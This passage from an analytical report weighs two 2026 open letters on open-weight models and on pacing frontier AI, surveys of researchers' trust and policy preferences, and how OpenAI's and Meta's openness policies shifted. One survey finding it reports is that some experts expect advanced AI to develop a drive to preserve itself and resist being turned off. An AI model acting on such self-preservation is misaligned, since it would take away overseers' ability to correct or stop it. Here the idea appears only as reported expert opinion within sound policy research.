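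No second coder has checked the entries in the table above, so no kappa can be calculated. Some of the Pacing claims would probably lower it, because their wording is deliberately vague and two careful coders could reasonably record different dangers. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that "emerging risks" could refer to models that hack companies today or to machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, agreed that the phrase was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" but approved, because it allowed people with different views of the danger to sign.

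Coders also need to agree in advance on whether to use background knowledge to interpret the letters. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter* (2026), the Open Weights letter came four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, but the letter never mentions China. Coders who consider only the words will miss what the signatories were probably trying to prevent, but if they use the news to interpret the letter, they may attribute a motive to some signatories who didn't have it.

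### Who signed

The two letters have different kinds of signatory, and those of Open Weights are organisations. Tom's Hardware describes the first 25 as including chipmakers, server vendors, cloud operators, software and security firms, and venture funds, none of which sold access to a closed frontier model. OpenAI, Google and Amazon signed later. Microsoft's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) gives a total of more than 270 signatories by 3 August. They include SpaceX, which owns xAI, but Anthropic is not among them.

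Individuals signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies. On 28 July the letter had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved by a GitHub user (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*). The signatories included 533 employees of Anthropic, 330 of OpenAI, 191 of Google and 62 of Meta. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that the letter had 1,324 signatories by 2 August, including Ilya Sutskever.

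Mowshowitz quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's on the first evening. These percentages don't measure how common a belief is among researchers, because people who hadn't signed may have disagreed, been too busy or never seen the letter. Mowshowitz also thought the organisers had concentrated on senior staff, who may hold different views from their colleagues.

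A company's signature may not reflect its employees' views, because a few executives can sign for tens of thousands of people. Meta was one of the first 25 signatories of Open Weights. Its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and on the same day Mark Zuckerberg said that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values", according to The Next Web. Comparing 270 companies with 1,324 employees as if they were votes would therefore be a mistake.

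The employees' letter wasn't entirely separate from their employers, since Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter.

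### What the signatories' comments add

By 28 July, 70 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* had added public comments in a personal capacity. Some of these comments give a clearer view than the letter does of who controls technology, and their views differ. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted companies to begin designing ways to coordinate "even before the USG gets involved", which suggests some faith in companies' ability to act by themselves. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic thought the risks "too consequential to be left to voluntary industry commitments alone" and wanted binding regulation. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted democratic processes, rather than individual companies, to decide the pace.

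Others worried about who would gain power from a slowdown. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines wrote that many slowdown proposals put control of AI in a few hands, and he signed because he thought designing a mechanism early would help avoid this. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI feared that rules covering only public models would push the most advanced capabilities into private systems "accessible only to a select few". The Open Weights letter includes a similar concern about concentration. Joseph Krisciunas, also of OpenAI, opposed regulatory capture and was wary of how any government might use AI, but still thought governments needed to understand what was coming.

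These people all wanted the same measure despite their different beliefs. Beliefs about who controls technology may therefore affect which details someone wants more than whether they support a broad request. But only about 6% of the signatories commented, and people with unusual reasons for signing may have been more likely to explain them.

### Why Anthropic declined to sign

Anthropic didn't sign the Open Weights letter, and critics accused it of wanting to ban open models to protect its business. In Anthropic's reply on 27 July, Amodei wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses.

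Amodei mainly feared that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, might build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or severe repression. He called it "irrelevant" to this danger whether such a government published its models, and thought the worst model might be one it trained in secret and gave only to its army and security services. He also feared that people would misuse AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that models would have serious alignment problems. Open weights could make these risks worse, because developers can't easily add safeguards to released models, monitor their use or withdraw them.

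Amodei proposed three measures: keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, acting against large-scale distillation (training one model on the answers of another), and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He thought distillation could bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones, but that China couldn't overtake the United States without American chips. He therefore thought governments could change how fast AI spreads, which in the simple model makes q partly a result of policy.

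Amodei disagreed with the letter mainly about who gains from openness, because he doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute. This disagreement is about N rather than who controls AI.

A testing requirement might still restrict open models more than closed ones. A closed model that fails a test can pass after its developer adds filters, but users of an open model can remove such filters. Amodei wanted test results to determine whether open models are riskier, and he mentioned research that might make them safer. The requirement's effect would depend on who wrote the tests and where they set the pass mark.

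### Can a company support both letters?

OpenAI signed the Open Weights letter and endorsed *Pacing the Frontier* within about a week. On 22 July, two days before the first letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI's spokesperson had also said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" and called for a national framework to evaluate new models.

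The two letters are mostly about different things, although The Next Web described them as showing "opposite instincts". The first is about whether people can download models, and the second is about how fast companies develop AI that can do AI research. A person could publish today's models and still want a way to slow the development of future ones. In the simple model, openness is better than secrecy only while N is low enough, so the same person could publish a coding assistant and withhold an automated researcher.

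The letters also use "control" in different senses. The Open Weights signatories ask which people will control AI, while the Pacing signatories ask whether people will control it at all. Bostrom called the first the political problem and the second the control problem. Someone can believe both that a few companies have too much power and that those companies could lose control of their own systems.

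The two positions would conflict if an open-weight model became able to automate AI research. Frontier companies could agree to slow down, but anyone with enough chips could download the model and continue. Such a model may arrive soon, since the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 approached the performance of the best American models in July, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anyone who supports both letters therefore needs to decide how capable a model can be and still be released openly. The Open Weights letter leaves room for such a limit by objecting only to "premature" restrictions, but neither letter proposes one.

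Openness could also make a slowdown easier to verify. Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, pointed out in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that the leading Chinese companies publish their models and that outsiders would notice if they stopped. He said this makes it easier for Americans to trust China than for China to trust Americans. But a company or government could keep publishing ordinary models while secretly training a better one, which was Amodei's main worry.

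### The critics' readings

Many critics thought revenue explained the signatories' positions better than belief did. Nvidia sells more chips when more organisations run their own models. Replit, a coding platform that signed the Open Weights letter, builds its products on other companies' models, and its president, Michele Catasta, welcomed the "price pressure" from cheap Chinese models. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available. Is it genuine?*, concluded that everyone speaking against a ban had a business interest in preventing it, though she thought some of their concern was probably genuine. The investor Kai-Fu Lee was more interested in who hadn't signed, according to The Next Web, and tagged Claude in his post.

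This explanation fits the first 25 signatories well, since none of them sold a closed frontier model. It fits OpenAI and Google less well, because both mostly sell closed models and might gain from restrictions on open ones. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may have feared government interference more than competition, after officials intervened in the release of its model and Anthropic's. That is plausible, but it also shows how easily a critic can find a commercial motive for signing or not signing. To test the explanation, someone would have to predict which companies would sign before seeing the list.

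Critics of *Pacing the Frontier* suspected that frontier companies wanted rules that would entrench their lead. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, had made a similar accusation about restrictions on open models. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech's Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, read the letters together as a plan for two tiers. Customisable models would become part of everyday life, while the few companies at the frontier would help define the dangers and write the rules meant to restrain them. In this reading, a company can support both letters without contradiction because it benefits from both.

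O'Callahan replied that he had signed because he agreed with the statement, and that everyone he knew who had signed was sincere. This is reasonable evidence that the signers he knew were sincere, but sincere employees can still support a rule that benefits their employer. Amodei answered that he opposed a ban even though it would protect American companies from competition, and that start-ups' and universities' less capable models should be exempt from testing. Anthropic had also endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that would require independent testing every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that broke the rules. OpenAI endorsed a weaker version without these provisions, according to Axios. Such rules could still entrench large companies, but Anthropic accepted penalties that would apply to itself.

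Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected more simply that the signatories could just stop. This objection applies more strongly to Amodei, who runs a company, than to an engineer who can only resign. The letter implies that if they did stop, the others would carry on. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. O'Callahan admitted that a trustworthy agreement would be very difficult, but thought China had its own reasons to want one.

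### What happened after the letters

After the July letter asked for an option to slow down, Amodei published an essay in September urging companies to slow frontier development. Other major developers supported it, as White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development as safety concerns grow*. Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity at large* (2026) refers to new commitments from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. This makes it harder to argue that the July letter was only meant to sound responsible, although committing to slow down doesn't mean the companies have done so.

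The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported in mid-September that fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's upcoming meeting. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier During September AI Dialogue* (2026) asked officials from both countries to discuss pacing frontier AI development at their dialogue that month. But Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026) warned that most institutions, including governments, couldn't keep up with AI.

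By mid-October, the US government had not imposed the general ban that the Open Weights signatories wanted to avoid. It had threatened in July to put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign organisations, but had not done so. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes narrower responses, including limits on government purchases and support for American open models. In October, Anthropic also changed its own products to make distillation harder, for example by stopping users from editing earlier parts of a conversation to extract Claude's reasoning. Amodei had asked the government in July to act against distillation, but Anthropic could take some measures itself.

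## Whether beliefs and preferred measures go together in surveys

A survey can show whether researchers who share a belief about who controls technology tend to want the same safeguards, if it asks the same people about both and someone compares the answers. Open letters can't show this because their signers select themselves. If beliefs about control shape preferences about safety, researchers who distrust companies should want more openness, those who trust the state should want it more involved, and those who think AI will spread anyway should see little point in secrecy.

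Few surveys can show whether beliefs about who controls technology are related to preferred safety measures. Most ask whom people trust rather than who they think is in control, and some teams asked about both control and safety measures but didn't report how the answers were related.

### Trust and publication in 2019

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 3,030 researchers emailed, 524 (17%) completed at least part of it in September and October 2019. This was three years before ChatGPT, when OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2 in stages, so the results are a poor guide to what researchers now think of the organisations the survey covered.

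Each respondent saw five organisations chosen at random from a longer list. They had to suppose that each one could strongly shape advanced AI, and then rate how far they trusted it to do so in the public's interest, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). Zhang and colleagues compared the averages with a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, which had asked similar but not identical questions:

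| Organisation | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Non-governmental scientific organisations | 2.12 | 1.35 |
| European Union | 1.98 | Not asked |
| United Nations | 1.74 | 1.06 |
| Google | 1.35 | 1.20 |
| US government | 0.94 | 1.05 |
| US military | 0.73 | 1.56 |
| Facebook | 0.58 | 0.78 |

About 100 researchers rated most organisations, but only 56, all working in the United States, rated the US military. Because the question is about an organisation that is already powerful, it measures something like a_f and a_g, the chances in the simple model that a controller abuses its position. A researcher could give Google a zero and still expect it to make all the important decisions.

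Most respondents (59%) agreed that institutions should review potentially harmful work before publishing it, in a discussion of at least an hour that could lead them to hold something back. While 84% thought researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22% said the same of the trained model. The average answer about models still favoured sharing, falling between encouraging researchers to share and requiring a very strong reason not to.

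Zhang and colleagues report no analysis of whether trust was related to views on publication. They compared those views only with respondents' familiarity with AI safety and how much priority they thought it should get. Both correlated positively with support for review before publication, at roughly 0.2 as implied by the published statistics, but neither was significantly related to how openly people wanted research shared. Someone can evidently want a serious review and also want most research published, so a survey that asks about only one of these may misjudge people's views.

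Nobody outside the team can make the missing comparison, because the researchers promised respondents privacy and did not release individual answers. Even the team would struggle with the narrowest version, because only about 37 people would have rated both their trust in OpenAI and the importance of sharing trained models, given how many people saw each item. A broader version looks feasible, since nearly everyone rated at least one company and 373 people answered the question about review.

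The published averages do allow a crude check, because the paper divides respondents by where they took their first degree:

| First degree | Trust in Google (0–3) | Trust in OpenAI (0–3) | Sharing the trained model (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 1.61 | 1.76 | 4.04 |
| North America | 1.43 | 1.44 | 3.16 |
| Europe | 1.12 | 1.36 | 3.29 |

The group that trusted these companies most also wanted the most sharing. If distrust of companies were the main reason for wanting openness, we would expect the opposite. But each average comes from only 25 to 45 people, and group averages can hide differences between individuals. Among those who studied in Asia, for example, the people who distrusted companies might still have been the keenest to share.

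### Trust and work for the military

Researchers' low trust in the military seems to fit their opposition to military work, but the opposition depended heavily on the kind of work. In the 2019 survey, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, and 20% strongly opposed work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies. For military logistics software, 6% strongly opposed the work and 44% supported it. The military would control both the weapons and the logistics software, so distrust of the military can't explain the whole difference.

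Of those asked about autonomous weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organisation decided to develop them. The question was hypothetical, and the number who would actually resign could be much smaller.

A survey by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, compared respondents' trust in the US government with their attitudes to one measure, working on AI projects funded by the Pentagon. For *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine”*, Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) wrote to about 4,000 people with AI skills at American companies and received 160 responses. Of the respondents, 38% felt positive about working on these projects, nearly 40% were neutral, and less than a quarter felt negative. Those with high trust in the government were more positive than those with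 little or none.

This is the most direct evidence from company staff that people who trust the state are more willing to work with it, a form of government partnership. But only 65 people answered the question about political trust, so the evidence is weak. Respondents who knew more about the Pentagon, or had worked on its projects, were more positive too. Their experience may have reassured them, or people who already liked the Pentagon may have been more willing to take the work.

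Aiken and colleagues also ran an experiment in which each respondent read about one of five possible contracts. Of those who read about predicting extreme weather for American disaster relief, 86% were willing to work on the project, compared with 42% of those who read about headsets that would make American soldiers more effective in battle. The Pentagon was the customer for both. Each group had only about 20 people, but the researchers assigned the contracts at random, so the difference probably comes from the projects themselves.

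Another question in the survey was closer to beliefs about control. Of the respondents, 46% thought that their input mattered when their company made decisions about funding, while 35% disagreed. Aiken and colleagues did not report which group was readier to protest against a contract.

Only a minority of respondents trusted the US government to develop AI in the public's interest, yet nearly everyone who answered a later question thought national governments should be responsible for dealing with AI's harmful consequences. People can doubt that a government would build AI well and still want it to regulate companies, so low trust in a government is a poor predictor of whether someone wants it involved.

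A larger survey followed in 2021, when the RAND Corporation questioned 1,178 software engineers. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* compares it with CSET's own survey and finds broadly similar results, with most technology workers accepting many military uses of AI. In RAND's survey, 71% were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised. RAND asked how comfortable people were with different uses, and CSET asked what they were willing to work on. Neither question measures beliefs about who controls technology. The response rates were very low, at 1.1% for RAND and, by this account, 1.4% for CSET. The original CSET report gave its rate as 4%, and the comparison does not explain the difference.

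### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, about 10% of the 1,090 people emailed. Two thirds were academics, and only 18 worked in industry. They rated nine statements about AI on a five-point scale and said when they thought people should build AGI, which Field defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

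Field found two clusters of answers. In the "controllable tool" cluster, people who thought future AI would have no goals of its own also tended to think that we could always turn it off and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. In the "uncontrollable agent" cluster, people expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself and thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

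Field clustered opinions rather than people, linking two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25. The clusters show which opinions go together, but not that experts belong to two separate camps, because the same pattern would appear if most of them were somewhere in the middle. Experts largely agreed on some points. For example, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

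Field found a link between belief and preference. People who wanted AGI soon rated their agreement that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly at 3.4 out of 5 on average, while those who never wanted it built averaged 1.8. But only 7% chose "never", so the second average probably comes from fewer than ten people. The sample also included ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme, who disagreed strongly with the statement and mostly wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon". Including a small group that differs from the rest on both questions can create a correlation across the whole sample even if there is none among everyone else.

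The survey's statements also concern whether people can control AI, not which people will control it. It measures preferences about speed, so it doesn't distinguish someone who wants a slow public project from someone who wants slow private ones. In an open answer, one respondent wrote that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways" rather than evil AI, a view that none of the nine statements could have recorded.

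Field also randomly assigned respondents one of four texts to read, including an extract from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and a news article that didn't mention AGI. Respondents' opinions hardly changed, so the experiment couldn't show whether changing people's beliefs also changes the measures they prefer, which a correlation can't show either.

### Trust and regulation among experts and the public

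In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts in the United States, published in April 2025, 53% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, and 56% worried more that it would regulate too little than too much. We can infer almost nothing from these totals about how the two opinions are related, because anywhere from 9% to 53% of the experts could have held both.

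Pew found that 60% of the experts at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Most surveys of AI researchers include far more people who don't work for companies, the less trusting group, than people who do.

Surveys of the general public are larger, and some of them do relate trust to preferred policies. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, used answers that 1,099 American adults gave in 2023. They measured trust in government, AI companies and AI technologies, along with how dangerous people thought AI was. They then used these to predict support for slowing AI development:

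| Predictor | Simple correlation | Effect after adjusting for other kinds of trust | Effect after also adjusting for perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | −0.05 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.41 | −0.27 | −0.14 |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.46 | −0.37 | −0.18 |
| Perceived risk | 0.60 | Not included | 0.49 |

The last two columns also adjust for age, income and similar characteristics. They show the change in support, in standard deviations, when the predictor rises by one standard deviation. Trust in companies goes with less support for slowing AI in every column. The result for trust in government is more complicated, since its simple correlation with support is close to zero.

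People who trusted the government also tended to trust companies, and people who trusted companies saw less need to slow them down. As a result, trust in government was barely correlated with wanting the government to slow AI development. But among people with the same levels of trust in companies and in AI, those who trusted the government more were more likely to want it to slow development. This fits the simple model, in which people's preferences depend on how much more they trust the state than the company.

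Only one of the three questions in the measure of trust in government asks about trust. The other two ask whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which is much closer to a belief about who controls technology. Based on the published correlations, the trust question alone would have an effect of only about 0.11, half that of the three questions together. Much of the association may therefore come from a belief that governments can control AI rather than from a belief that they mean well.

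Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, did not find the same pattern. They surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. After adjusting for other characteristics, neither trust in government nor trust in technology companies was significantly related to agreeing that AI requires regulation, though people who thought AI was risky agreed more. The wording of the survey questions may explain some of the difference. Agreement that AI requires regulation was high in every country, which leaves less variation for trust to explain. Bullock and colleagues asked about slowing or banning AI, which is more divisive.

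Lundgren and Tallberg also ran an experiment in which people chose between pairs of proposed rules. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety ahead of innovation. That gap was about four times as large as the one between government rules and self-regulation by companies. On average, people cared more about the aim of the rules than about who would be in charge of them.

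Even so, preferences varied by country. People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred government rules, while Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by companies. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people turn to private regulation where the state seems less able to govern complicated technology. If so, these preferences partly reflect beliefs about who is capable of control. But AI researchers know far more about companies than most people do, so their beliefs may relate to their preferences differently.

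### Why a real association can look weak

Survey answers are imprecise. A person may misread a question, choose "agree" on Monday and "neutral" on Friday, or have a view that none of the options fits. Statisticians call the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people the reliability of a question. Low reliability makes correlations look smaller than they are:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first question × reliability of the second)

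Suppose the true correlation between believing that founders decide and wanting open weights is 0.4. If the belief question has a reliability of 0.5 and the question about the measure has a reliability of 0.6, the observed correlation is 0.4 × √(0.5 × 0.6), or about 0.22.

A weaker correlation takes more people to detect. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result if the association is real. For that, they would need about 47 respondents to detect the correlation of 0.4 with perfect questions, but about 160 to detect the observed 0.22.

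Aiken and colleagues had 65 answers about political trust, and a survey of that size would detect a correlation of 0.22 only about 42% of the time. Any significant result would also overstate that correlation, because with 65 people only correlations of at least 0.24 are significant. Judging by the p-values in Field's paper, about 80 people answered each pair of questions, which gives a roughly even chance of detecting the same correlation. The 25 interviews with AI researchers would have reliably detected only correlations above about 0.5.

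The assumed reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 may be too high. Bullock and colleagues averaged three questions to measure trust in government and another three to measure support for slowing AI, with reliabilities of 0.64 and 0.77. A standard formula implies that single questions of the same quality would have reliabilities of about 0.37 and 0.53. A true correlation of 0.4 would then appear as 0.18, and detecting it would take nearly 250 people.

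Asking more questions is an easy remedy. If researchers asked three questions about the belief and three about the measure, each as reliable as in the first example, the observed correlation would rise to about 0.31 and they would need only about 78 respondents. Each set of three would have to be about the same thing, though. A score that combined trust in a company with forecasts about its power would be hard to interpret.

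Some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey, which makes unrelated statements look related. Recruitment can distort the result in either direction. If mainly people with strong and consistent opinions reply, beliefs and preferences will look more closely connected than they are among researchers in general. If only people with similar opinions reply, their answers will vary too little to reveal a connection.

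Vague terms cause a different problem, because *open source* and *regulation* can each refer to several policies, and researchers may support one and reject another. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed AI researchers on what governments should do about AI that has experiences of its own. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rejected both doing nothing (−1.17) and a ban (−0.91), but were nearly neutral about regulating now (−0.09). A survey with only one of these questions could make the same people look like supporters or opponents of regulation, depending on the question.

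Definitions also change between surveys. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 68% of the researchers wanted AI safety to have more priority, up from 47% in a similar survey in 2016. Some of the increase may come from the later survey's broader definition of safety research, which included making systems more robust and trustworthy as well as better at doing what their operators intend.

A larger sample doesn't make up for a question about the wrong belief. The University College London survey had 4,260 respondents, enough to detect a correlation as small as 0.04, but its question about inevitability wasn't about who will control AI. The surveys of company staff had more relevant questions but too few respondents. At the rate Aiken and colleagues obtained answers about political trust, a team would have to invite nearly 10,000 people to get 160 answers.

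## Whether beliefs shape measures or interests shape both

Even a large survey with the right questions could show only that beliefs and preferred measures are correlated, not why. Researchers who expect AI to spread may want open weights because of that belief, or they may have picked up both opinions at a company that publishes its models.

Suppose one company publishes its models, another keeps them secret, and each has 500 researchers. At the open company, 70% think diffusion is inevitable and 70% want open weights. At the closed company, both figures are 30%. Suppose also that the two opinions are unrelated within each company. A survey of all 1,000 researchers would still find that 58% of those who think diffusion is inevitable want open weights, compared with 42% of the rest, and the gap would be due entirely to the difference between employers.

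At least four explanations could account for an association like this:

| Explanation | How it works | When a person changes job | When a company changes its business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief first | A theory of control leads people to prefer certain measures | Her preferences stay the same unless her beliefs change | Leaders change a policy after changing their minds |
| Employer influence | Income and colleagues shape both beliefs and preferences | Both drift towards those of her new colleagues | Both change among the staff who stay |
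| Self-selection | People choose employers that fit their beliefs | Her beliefs fitted the new employer before she moved | Staff who no longer fit leave, and different people join |
| Justification | People state beliefs that defend decisions already made | She takes the job first and finds the reasons later | The policy changes first and the stated beliefs follow |

Several of these can be true of the same person. A researcher might join a company because she trusts its leaders, come to share their opinion of open weights after two years there, and then use that opinion to defend a release she had no part in.

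Comparing only people with the same employer would remove the gap in the example, but it could also hide a real effect. If a belief leads people to join a certain company, and working there changes which measures they want, the belief has influenced their choice of measures through the job. Changes over time are more informative. OpenAI and Meta have both reversed their policies on openness, and both gave reasons at the time.

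### OpenAI from GPT-2 to gpt-oss

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only a version less than a tenth of its size, saying it worried about malicious uses such as fake news and spam. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November, by which time it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

During those nine months, OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary (in March) and received a $1 billion investment from Microsoft (in July). If OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 to sell it, it's hard to see why it gave the whole model away once it had an investor to satisfy. Some researchers instead suspected a publicity stunt, which would be a different kind of interest. But the belief clearly came before the policy, since the founders had agreed privately in 2016 to share less as they got closer to building AI, and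 OpenAI had said much the same in its 2018 Charter.

The later decisions are harder to interpret. In June 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through a commercial interface. It said that revenue would pay for its research, that few outsiders could afford to run such a large model, and that it could respond to misuse more easily if it kept control. In March 2023 it withheld even the size of GPT-4, citing both competition and safety. Sutskever told an interviewer that month that competition was the more important reason for the time being, and that OpenAI had been wrong to share its work so openly.

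The 2016 email shows that, long before OpenAI had anything to sell, Sutskever expected it to stop sharing. Someone who had only that interview would probably conclude that the belief followed the policy, since OpenAI had by then been selling access to closed models for almost three years. Dating people's beliefs from their public statements can therefore make a sincere belief look like an excuse. But a belief that came first can also be convenient later, and we can't tell from the emails whether OpenAI would have acted on it if secrecy had cost money instead of earning it.

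OpenAI moved partly back towards openness in 2025. DeepSeek published its R1 model on 20 January. Eleven days later, Altman wrote on Reddit that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that open source wasn't the company's highest priority. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models on 5 August, after delaying them for more safety tests, and presented them as a way to spread American AI built on democratic values.

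OpenAI's stated belief changed six months before its policy did, but both changed after DeepSeek, a competitor, gave away a strong model. That release was a reason to think that AI would spread anyway (a higher q in the simple model), and it also meant that OpenAI could lose developers to a free alternative. Because it affected both the belief and the interest, the order of the changes doesn't help much in telling which one led to the new policy. Two days after gpt-oss, OpenAI launched GPT-5, a stronger model, and kept it closed. That choice fits a company protecting its revenue as well as one withholding only its most dangerous model.

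### Meta from Llama to Muse Spark

Meta's openness began partly by accident. In February 2023 it offered the first Llama model to approved researchers, and somebody leaked the weights within about a week. That July Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that let most companies use it commercially.

Mark Zuckerberg made his fullest case for openness in July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1. He argued that open models would prevent a few companies from concentrating power and would be safer. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* quotes his argument that if everyone has similar models, governments and institutions with more computing power can "check bad actors with less compute". Brockman had made a similar argument for OpenAI in 2016.

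Zuckerberg was also frank about Meta's interests. He wrote that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model", so publishing them didn't undercut Meta's revenue as it would a closed developer's. Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones, and he didn't want to depend on a competitor's technology again. His belief about who controls technology and his company's interest were nearly the same here, because Meta was one of the parties that a more powerful supplier might control. Both motives rest on that fact, so checking which appeared first won't separate them.

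Even in 2024, Zuckerberg allowed for an exception to his position, saying on a podcast that a big change in what models could do might make it irresponsible to publish them (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). In July 2025, a month after setting up a new research division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, he wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He told investors that week that some models were becoming too large for most outsiders to run, and that sharing them might mainly help competitors.

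Meta then kept its best model closed. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark for its own products and offered a few partners a private preview. Fortune (2026) considered the model more proprietary than its rivals' paid models. Meta said it hoped to open later versions. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called the launch a clean break from Llama, which had received a middling reaction.

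In the *Wall Street Journal* in late July, Zuckerberg asked whether superintelligence would be "centralized and restricted to a few institutions" or would empower everyone (Washington Examiner, *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*, 2026). About a week later, Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 with closed weights. Five days later, on 10 August, it promised to open them (Patience, *Meta Reopens Its Models*, 2026). It published the weights on 15 October.

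Zuckerberg's stated theory of control hardly changed during this period, so it can't by itself explain why Meta's policy changed twice. He warned about concentrated power in 2024, when Meta's best models were open, and again in July 2026, when its best model was closed. In August he told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that centralisation worried him more than "any of the specific risks others are talking about".

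A growing fear of dangerous capabilities could explain the closure, and Zuckerberg had already raised this concern in the 2024 podcast. It explains the reopening less well, because Meta published a newer version of the model it had withheld in April. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta says that it gave the model extra safety training and that the model met the thresholds in its safety framework. By then, strong Chinese open-weight models had also appeared, which reduced the extra harm that one more release could do.

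Commercial explanations fit at least as well. Nolan's *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (2026) suggests that Meta wanted to regain momentum after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic, and that openness gave it a political argument for support from users and the government. Patience sees the releases mainly as a way to distribute Meta's AI on hardware the company doesn't control. By October the open model was also no longer Meta's best. AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Meta rated it below Muse Wonder, which had come out three days earlier. Like OpenAI, Meta kept a better model closed while releasing a good one openly.

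Zuckerberg promised in August that Meta's board would approve the safety criteria for releases and check whether each release met them. Since he controls most of the votes that elect the board, this promise will reassure people who believe boards can constrain founders more than those who doubt it.

### People who acted against their interests

Companies have to earn money, so it's no surprise that their policies tend to fit their interests. Individuals are a better test of the view that researchers believe and recommend whatever benefits them. If that view is right, no researcher would give up much for a belief.

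Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and expected to lose shares that he put at about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later let him keep them, but he couldn't have counted on that when he refused. He then signed the "right to warn" letter. His case is hard to reconcile with the view that interests alone shape both researchers' beliefs and the safety measures they choose, though it is only one case and he risked an unusual amount.

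Other protesters gave up less. Most staff who signed letters against their employers' military work kept their jobs. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning very capable systems, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic within two weeks. When rival companies compete for the same researchers, a person can leave on principle without losing much income, so researchers can easily choose employers who share their beliefs.

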